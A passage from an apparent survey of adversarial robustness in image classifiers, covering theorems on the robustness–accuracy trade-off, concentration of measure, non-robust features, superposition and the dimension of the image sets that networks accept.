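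With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR image, η is 0.054, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. Its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time, so it is much more accurate than the strong feature.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η, or about 0.11, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This moves their mean from ηy to −ηy, so the average gives the right answer only 0.13% of the time. The same budget barely moves the strong feature, which is always near +1 or −1.

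| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

No cleverer classifier can have the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean error is at most δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta .$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

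The proof uses two situations that look identical to the classifier. In 5% of the clean examples with label +1, the strong feature is −1 while the weak features point to +1, and an accurate classifier must answer +1. In 95% of the examples with label −1, the strong feature is correct, and the attacker can shift the weak features to make these examples look the same as the first group. A robust classifier must still answer −1. Each point of clean accuracy gained by answering +1 therefore loses 19 points of robust accuracy.

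This conflict comes from the distribution itself, so more data can't remove it. Schmidt and colleagues' robust classifier, by contrast, only needs enough examples. The training method still determines whether the classifier favors clean or robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved, for slightly larger η, that a standard linear classifier trained in the ordinary way on unlimited data has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, its clean and robust accuracy both equal the accuracy of the strong feature.

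Experiments on real images fit this account. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it with the full training set. One possible reason is that an ordinary network needs many images to learn weak features, and adversarial training prevents networks from using those features. The theorem cannot establish whether photographs contain enough of these features to force a trade-off.

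### Splitting the robust error

The theory behind TRADES starts from an exact identity. Zhang and colleagues divided the robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{clean}} + R_{\text{boundary}} .$$

The clean error is the share of images that the classifier mislabels without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attack can push them across.

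The identity does not imply a trade-off, because both parts can be zero. Zhang and colleagues showed that a trade-off can occur by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that matches the labels exactly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has an error of 50% on both measures. The example depends on the classes being so close together that an attacker can move a point to where the true label is different, whereas an attack within the standard budgets isn't supposed to change what a photograph shows.

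Neither part of the error is easy to minimise directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues therefore proved a bound that uses a smooth loss φ:

$$R_{\text{robust}} - R^*_{\text{clean}} \;\leq\; \psi^{-1}\!\left(R_\phi - R_\phi^*\right) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \leq \varepsilon} \phi\!\left(\frac{f(x')\,f(x)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here f(x) is a score whose sign gives the label, R_φ is the average loss on clean images, and the stars mark the lowest achievable values. The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess loss into excess mistakes. The last term is large when an attack can change the sign of the score. These two terms became the two parts of the TRADES loss, with β = 1/λ. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the bound is essentially tight in the worst case. In a test on handwritten 1s and 3s, its two sides differed by less than 0.007.

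How much the second goal lowers clean accuracy depends on the data. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by almost 10 points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16%, while accuracy under attack rose from 91.09% to 95.65%. Because the drop nearly disappears on MNIST, an easier dataset, it can't be a general law of robust classification.

Standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 seems to give up some accuracy without gaining any robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues identified training images that the network could be made to mislabel by an attack limited to a tenth of the usual perturbation size. Attacking these images more weakly during training had almost no effect on the final robustness, and choosing a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the remaining images greatly reduced robustness.

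### Concentration of measure

A more pessimistic argument comes from geometry. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any region that occupies a reasonable share of the space. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If the images a classifier gets wrong form such a region, almost every image is close to one of them.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this question using two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a small network on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point was on, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new points. Yet a gradient attack that stayed on the inner sphere found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere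 was 1.25 apart.

They proved that this follows from a small error rate and the geometry of the sphere. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest mistake can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the function from randomized smoothing that converts a probability into standard deviations. The best case for the defender is to collect all the mistakes in a single cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so even a cap containing 1% of the surface reaches almost that far.

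In 500 dimensions, a 1% error rate allows an average distance of at most 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. The networks in the experiment came close to the bound, so the only way to make them much more robust was to make them more accurate. If photographs behaved like these spheres, robustness would improve very slowly even while clean accuracy improved rapidly.

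The bound applies only to classifiers that make some mistakes, and some learning methods avoid it even on this dataset. Gilmer and colleagues found a classifier with no errors by using unlimited data to train a network of a more suitable form, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. When they trained the same network on only a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length and adversarial examples existed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that another method, which links nearby points into a graph, gives a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

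Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every concentrated space. They start from a classifier that is wrong on, say, 1% of inputs. Concentration implies that at least half of all inputs are close to that 1%. Applying concentration again implies that almost all inputs are close to that half, and therefore fairly close to a mistake. When an input consists of n independent parts, changing a number of parts proportional to √n is enough to reach a mistake from almost any input. They left open whether images are concentrated. There was no strong reason to assume so, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

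### A theorem for perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for any initial mistakes. Their images fill the cube of all possible pixel values from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier assigns class c to no more than half of this cube, and the probability density of images in that class is never above U. Then, in the form given by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, a random image of class c is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε with probability at least

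$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon} .$$

Whether this result is meaningful depends on the density limit U. If a class were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and the formula would give at least 85% at the standard L2 budget of 0.5 and over 99% at a budget of 1, so no defence could work.

But suppose each pixel value in a class is confined to half of its range. The class then occupies a tiny part of the cube, and for a CIFAR-sized image U is 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The formula guarantees an adversarial example only once ε reaches about 26. Spread evenly over all the pixel values, that changes each one by 47% of the brightness range, which would ruin the picture. Real classes have much more structure than this, so we can probably conclude nothing from the theorem about small changes to photographs.

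It is also weak for the L∞ budget that most of the research uses. At ε = 8/255 the formula gives a negative probability even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues showed that some regions of the cube really do expand that slowly under L∞ changes, so the weakness doesn't come only from a loose proof.

They also tested whether high dimension is the problem by replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels. Doubling an image's width and height this way quadruples the number of pixels. They proved that it doubles both the L2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier and the L2 norm of the image, so the fundamental difficulty is unchanged. Ordinary networks still became much easier to fool as the digits grew, so their growing vulnerability was a failure of training. Adversarially trained networks followed the theoretical scaling closely.

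Image complexity seemed to affect robustness more than image size. An MNIST digit enlarged to 3,136 values is about as large as a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. Yet the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that varied image classes are less concentrated around simple patterns, which lowers the maximum robustness a classifier can reach, though their experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from weaknesses in training.

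### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared real images at several resolutions. As resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially shrinking share of the space of possible images, so U grew and the theorem's guarantee became empty. Yet attacks became easier at higher resolution, both on ordinary networks and on ones built to be more robust. These theorems therefore don't explain why large images are harder to defend. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the data combined with the geometry, or the design of the networks.

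Their finding about shrinking classes is mildly encouraging. They cite a theorem by Pal and colleagues that robustness is possible only if at least one class is localised in roughly this way. The classes also have to be far enough apart.

Other researchers estimated directly how much robustness concentration allows on CIFAR-10. For a classifier with clean error of at least α, the best possible robust accuracy is

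$$1 - \min_{\mu(E)\,\geq\,\alpha} \mu(E_\varepsilon),$$

where E is the set of images it gets wrong, E_ε is every image within ε of that set, and μ measures the share of images in a set. The defender looks for a set of mistakes that grows as little as possible when the attacker's reach is added. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) began this work and found a large gap between the estimated limit and the best networks of the time.

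Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among sets with a flat boundary. These sets are the best choice for some simple distributions, and there is an exact formula for an image's distance to the boundary. They raised the estimate of the best possible robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 82% to above 93%. The best networks reach about 75%, so concentration can't explain most of the remaining failures.

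This estimate assumes a classifier whose errors all fall in one region placed to maximise robustness, so it doesn't show that anyone can train a 93% robust classifier. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, pointed out that the best region can be deep inside a class, where the images are easy to recognise. Real networks, however, make their mistakes on ambiguous images.

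They therefore required the mistakes to fall on images with uncertain labels, using a dataset in which many people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's uncertainty is

$$1 - (\text{share choosing the official label}) + (\text{largest share choosing another}).$$

If 60% of people say "cat", the official label, and 40% say "dog", the uncertainty is 0.8. It is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one. With this requirement, the estimated ceiling was much lower and closer to what networks achieve.

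The lower ceiling applies to classifiers whose mistakes resemble those of current networks. A classifier that handled ambiguous images better could exceed it. Zhang and Evans suggest letting the classifier decline to answer on uncertain images. This might make deployed systems more robust, but it would change the task that RobustBench measures.

### Limits on learning and on network size

A robust classifier might exist but take too much computation to find. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm can find one from relatively few examples, although it may need exponential time. They also constructed a two-class task in which a simple linear rule is easy to learn but not robust. A robust rule exists, and the examples contain enough information to find it,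 but no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can do so. Algorithms in this model use only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened both halves of the result. In its task, the robust classifier tolerates changes about as large as the examples themselves, and learning the task is hard for any efficient algorithm under a standard cryptographic assumption. The task is hard because it uses pseudo-random generators, whose output is designed to hide the pattern that produced it.

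These theorems limit what efficient algorithms can learn, rather than which classifiers can exist, and they apply only to tasks constructed for the purpose. They show that failing to train a robust network is no evidence that none exists, but not that recognising cats and trucks is hard in this way. There is no obvious reason why the class of a photograph would be hidden in it the way a message is hidden in a code.

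A different argument concerns the number of weights. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke considered a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow. They proved that its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} ,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. About n parameters can be enough to fit the examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. The proof assumes that the data are concentrated, or are a mixture of concentrated groups, and that the model's parameters have reasonable sizes.

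For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, nd is about 154 million. WideResNet-28-10 has 36.5 million weights and WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million, so by this rough count the largest networks are already big enough. The law is consistent with the finding that adversarial training needs larger networks than ordinary training. But it limits only small models that memorise their training data, including the noise in the labels, and a network that is large enough may still not be robust.

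*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites even narrower results, proofs by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues that trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples. These proofs cover only one kind of network and one kind of training, so a different design or training method could avoid the problem.

### How far apart are the classes?

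Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply most directly to the pessimists in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured the L∞ distance from each image to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives budgets and distances in brightness levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. Restricted ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Dataset | Attack budget | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images |
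|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

On CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels differ by 54 brightness levels in at least one value. An attacker who moved both towards each other could reduce that difference by only 16 levels. The SVHN and ImageNet figures exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

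If every two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It measures the distance from an image to each class and chooses the nearest. The proof takes one step. An attack of size r leaves an image within r of its own class, and it cannot bring the image closer than r to any other:

$$\text{distance to another class} \;\geq\; 2r - r = r \;\geq\; \text{distance to its own class}.$$

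An attack smaller than r can't even create a tie. This classifier's scores also change slowly as the image changes, like those of the Lipschitz networks used for certification.

Yang and colleagues used this result to answer Tsipras and colleagues. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, which has one strong feature and many weak ones, the classes overlap, and the attacker's budget is at least as large as the distance between the class means of each weak feature. Real datasets seem to have neither property. Yang and colleagues also cite other researchers' estimates, based on optimal transport, that standard datasets have no unavoidable robust error at typical budgets.

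The reply is convincing that such a classifier exists but gives little guidance on how to learn one. The theorem requires the distance to every possible image of a class, and a training set contains only a sample. A new photograph of a truck may be further from every truck in the training set than from some picture of a ship. Closer pairs with different labels would also appear in a larger set of images, though Yang and colleagues reasonably argue that they must be rare, since none appear in the test sets. L∞ separation is also easy to satisfy, because two photographs need to differ strongly in only one of 3,072 values.

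Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may rely on fragile features for their accuracy, so training them to ignore those features would still make them less accurate. The two papers are therefore compatible if the trade-off comes from how networks learn.

Yang and colleagues' experiments support that reading. Like Schmidt and colleagues, they found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks did far better on attacked training images than on attacked test images (about 93% against 43.5%). Adding dropout narrowed this gap and, for TRADES, improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. With β = 3 on SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. With β = 6 on CIFAR-10, the gains were 0.2 and 3.7 points. If the trade-off were unavoidable in principle, a standard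 regularisation method would not improve both kinds of accuracy. Dropout is not a general solution, though, because it didn't help Mądry and colleagues' method on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

### Human vision and mixed classifiers

People are the usual example of a classifier that is both accurate and robust, since adversarial changes rarely alter what they see. Human vision shows that a good deal of robustness is compatible with useful accuracy, which rules out the most pessimistic readings of the theorems, but it doesn't show that robustness requires no loss of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues note that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision may have given up some accuracy for robustness. People have also faced only weaker tests, because nobody can run a white-box attack on a person. The discussion of the benchmark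 covers the results of those tests.

A more practical way to reduce the cost is to combine an ordinary network with a robust one. In the simplest version, the classifier averages their class probabilities:

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}} .$$

If α = 0.6 and the attacker controls the ordinary network completely, the attacker can add at most 0.4 to the score of a wrong class. The combined answer cannot change if the robust network's probability for the correct class stays more than 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, above that of every other class. When this margin is smaller, the ordinary network can determine the answer, and on clean images it is usually right. The method works well if the robust network is confident when it is right, even under attack, and less confident when it is wrong.

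MixedNUTS, a 2024 method by Bai and colleagues, builds on this idea without retraining either network. It has the smallest clean-accuracy gap of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks in the L∞ category of Bunzel's comparison. Its clean accuracy is 95.23%, which is 4.27 points behind the best ordinary network and about the same as an ordinary WideResNet. Mixing mainly recovers clean accuracy, though. On images where the robust network has low confidence, the attacker only has to fool the ordinary one, which is easy.

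Wu and colleagues' vision transformer has since reached 95.76% clean accuracy without mixing. This is only 0.24 points below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 of 2016, although the transformer, unlike the WideResNet, was trained on synthetic images.

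## What do networks learn that makes them fragile?

The theorems on high-dimensional geometry don't explain most of the failures on CIFAR-10, so researchers have also looked for the cause in what networks learn from their training images. A good explanation has to account for several facts. A small change designed to fool a network does so, while random noise of the same size rarely does. A change designed for one network often fools another. Adversarial training makes networks more robust but usually lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. A network trained on attacked photographs, nearly all of them with the wrong label, can still learn to classify ordinary photographs.

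### Local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks behave almost linearly around each image, so thousands of tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output, as they do in the cat and dog classifier. This explains why aimed changes fool networks more easily than random noise does, and why one-step attacks such as FGSM work.

It also implies that one step should be nearly the best possible attack, and that less linear networks should be harder to fool. Neither prediction has held up well. On Mądry and colleagues' network, PGD's many small steps did more damage than FGSM's single large one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The k-winners-take-all defence, which was far from linear, failed completely. If anything, linearity helps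 robustness, since keeping the loss closer to linear stabilises one-step adversarial training.

The account's bigger gap is that it doesn't explain why training produces weights an attacker can exploit. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the robust classifier and the fragile one are both linear and differ only in the features they use.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks are fragile because they use patterns that really do predict the class but that a small change can reverse. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

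$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \geq \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0 .$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards a network for any useful feature, robust or not.

A feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose one measurement of an image averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. Its sign is right 84% of the time. A second measurement averages only +0.1 or −0.1, but with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its sign is right 98% of the time. An attacker who can shift either measurement by 0.2 reduces the second's accuracy to 2%, but the first's only to 79%. A measurement's reliability depends on how large the difference between classes is relative to its normal variation, while the attacker is limited by the absolute size of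 the shift. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a pair of Gaussian classes, vulnerability comes from this mismatch.

To find out whether photographs contain such features, they built a training set in which almost nothing else could help:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a target class.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign the image to the target class.
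4. Label the altered image with the target class and discard the true label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images, then test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

In one version the target class was random. In the other it was the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer was labeled "dog". The researchers repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes, using an L2 perturbation budget of 3.

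| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the most informative because the visible content of its images points to the wrong answer. A network that learned from what people can see would label every cat a deer and score close to zero. The new network labelled 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

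The researchers also tried the reverse, removing non-robust features from the training images. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both images in the same way. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. Features that the robust network ignores were unrelated to that label, so they were useless for learning. The next table shows the results of training networks on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks.

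| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, L2 0.25 | Under attack, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the images was enough for ordinary training to produce a partly robust network. The control in the third row rules out the rebuilding itself as the cause. But at the full budget, training on the rebuilt images gave less than a third of the robustness that adversarial training did, so fragile features in the data may not be the only problem.

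The account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class dataset. The original ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from that dataset.

### Objections and replies

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently rebuilt the mislabelled datasets and got the same effect, though there was disagreement about what it meant.

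Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attacks also strengthened robust features slightly. In the random-label dataset, robust features start out uncorrelated with the label, so even a slight shift towards the target class creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on this dataset using only ten provably robust features, and it scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10. When trained on the next-class dataset instead, it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 63.3% in the first table therefore overstates what non-robust features contribute, but Goh's results don't undermine the 43.7% for the next-class dataset.

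Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when no attack has altered the images. Wallace trained a network for two passes through CIFAR-10, until it got 63.1% of test images right, then collected the 18,768 training images that it mislabelled. A new network trained only on those images and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the real test set. Wallace concluded that wrong labels from a trained network leak information about that network, a form of distillation. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had already proposed that features pass between networks in this way. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will call a horse on grass a frog, and a second network can learn the association from that mistake. The reply is fair, but Wallace's result means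 that learning from wrong labels doesn't prove the features involved are fragile. The conclusion that they are fragile depends on how little the images were changed in the original experiment.

The most important objection is from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The attack pushed one network towards the target class while keeping ten other networks' answers correct, which cancels whatever the networks have in common. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

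| Attack used to build the training set | Also fools a newly trained network | New network's accuracy on test images | New network answers "next class" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack fooled its own target 98.6% of the time, so a network has many weaknesses specific to it. Networks trained on these examples learned from the visible content and got nearly everything wrong. Even when the examples came from ordinary PGD, the new network classified images by their visible content more often than by the hidden patterns at this perturbation budget. The strength of the original effect evidently depends on the attack.

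Nakkiran also made a dataset where fragility can't come from non-robust features. It contains all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. But after a ResNet-18 had memorised 99.9% of 10,000 training examples, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from bending its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels.

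Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results and said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset alone is responsible. They still claim that fixing the bugs won't be enough, because networks would still learn fragile features that help them classify. This narrower claim is well supported, and it explains why robustness did not rise with clean accuracy. Researchers still don't know how much of the problem each cause accounts for. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) proposes using an ensemble of networks to measure whether a particular adversarial example relies on non-robust features.

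It is also unclear what the features look like. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that they are mostly small patterns entangled with larger ones that people recognise, not just statistical accidents of the dataset. In its experiments, attacks built on robust networks transferred to other networks better than attacks built on ordinary ones, which would be expected if altering the large pattern also alters the small ones.

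### Biomedical images

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained on the mislabelled images beat chance on all five. They reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where chance is 50%. These scores are averaged over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Because the study used only random labels, some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh found.

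The study also compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on images degraded by noise, blur, contrast changes and compression:

| Dataset | Training | Original test images | Degraded test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

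Discouraging networks from using non-robust features lowered their accuracy by 2 to 12 points on the original images. On degraded images, it raised accuracy by 8 to 33 points for every dataset except the chest X-rays. Non-robust features therefore help mainly when new images closely resemble the training images. Test images usually do, so competing on clean accuracy favours networks that use these features. Training the ordinary networks on degraded images might have narrowed the gap on those images, but Mouton and colleagues did not do this.

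### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how networks store features, rather than which features they use. Interpretability researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with n outputs has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most images, however, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. When feature i is active with strength aᵢ, the layer's reading of feature j is

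$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,\langle v_i, v_j\rangle ,$$

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the two directions and ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ measures their overlap. The sum is interference. On ordinary images it stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "cat" by 0.5, even if none of them has anything to do with cats. This is the arithmetic of the linear account again, with a reason for the exploitable weights.

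Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on a toy model that squeezes 100 input features through 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) .$$

They controlled superposition by varying how often features appeared in the data. When every feature is always present, overlap between features does more harm than good. As features become rarer, the model stores more than 20 of them. Across 30 models, with each feature present 10% to 100% of the time, vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per hidden unit. The correlation was about 0.99 for an attack tailored to the toy model. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the models stored features in opposite pairs.

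They also intervened in the other direction and found that adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs reduced the number of features stored at a given level of rarity. In one pair they compared closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Robust models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

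The evidence from real networks is more indirect, because nobody can yet list all the features of an image classifier or change how much they overlap. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of features. The outputs of adversarially trained ResNet-18s were easier to rebuild than those of ordinary ones, which suggests less superposition, though other changes in the outputs could have the same effect. In the last stage of the network, PGD attacks raised the average number of active dictionary features from 126 to 351, while FGSM attacks raised it only to 128. Since FGSM also fools ordinary networks, an attack doesn't seem to need to activate many extra features to succeed.

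Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made sharper predictions. In their toy task, each input contains separate evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore check that an attack hadn't changed the correct answer. A narrow linear layer forces the classes to overlap. To turn class j into class k, the best change within an L2 budget is

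$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

where W_e maps the input to the narrow layer and w_j and w_k are the directions that read out the two classes. PGD's changes matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. That is weak evidence for superposition, because the same formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this shape, with or without overlap. Their result on transfer is more informative. As separately trained models came to arrange their features more alike, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted patterns in vision transformers trained on small photographs, most of which had an added narrow layer.

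Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but isn't required for it. The evidence seems to fit this conclusion better than Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that superposition may be the primary cause. Ordinary networks don't become robust with size, and CLIP still scores 0% under attack, though we might expect much larger networks to be less fragile if superposition were the primary cause, because they have more room for features. This doesn't refute the suggestion, since larger networks may also learn more features.

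The explanations based on superposition and non-robust features could both be correct. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. In its experiments, the abandoned features had interfered with others more than the retained ones did. If this is right, superposition falls partly because the network's features change.

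### The dimension of what a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from the images a network accepts as examples of a class, including ones that no person would. They call the set of images to which a network gives class c with high confidence its perceptual manifold:

$$\text{PM}_c = \{\, x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9 \,\} .$$

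To sample from it, they start with random noise, change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of class c, clip any value outside the permitted range, and stop once the probability exceeds 90%. From up to a million such samples per class they compute the participation ratio,

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the λⱼ measure how much the samples vary along each of D perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is along one direction and D if it is the same along all of them. The researchers also estimate dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples. That method gives about 20 for natural CIFAR-10 images of one class and at least 500 for an ordinary network's manifold.

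| Images from CIFAR-10 classes | Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | | About 10 |
| Accepted by an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 0% | About 3,060 of 3,072 |
| Accepted by a network trained with one-step attacks | 43.21% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | Above 70% | About 250 on average |

On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural photographs. CLIP's ratio was about as high, whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters. Samples from most networks look like noise to a person. For a few classes in the most robust networks, with ratios of about 80 to 140, some samples look like a horse, a dog or a deer.

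Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so every image is close to it. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random point is about

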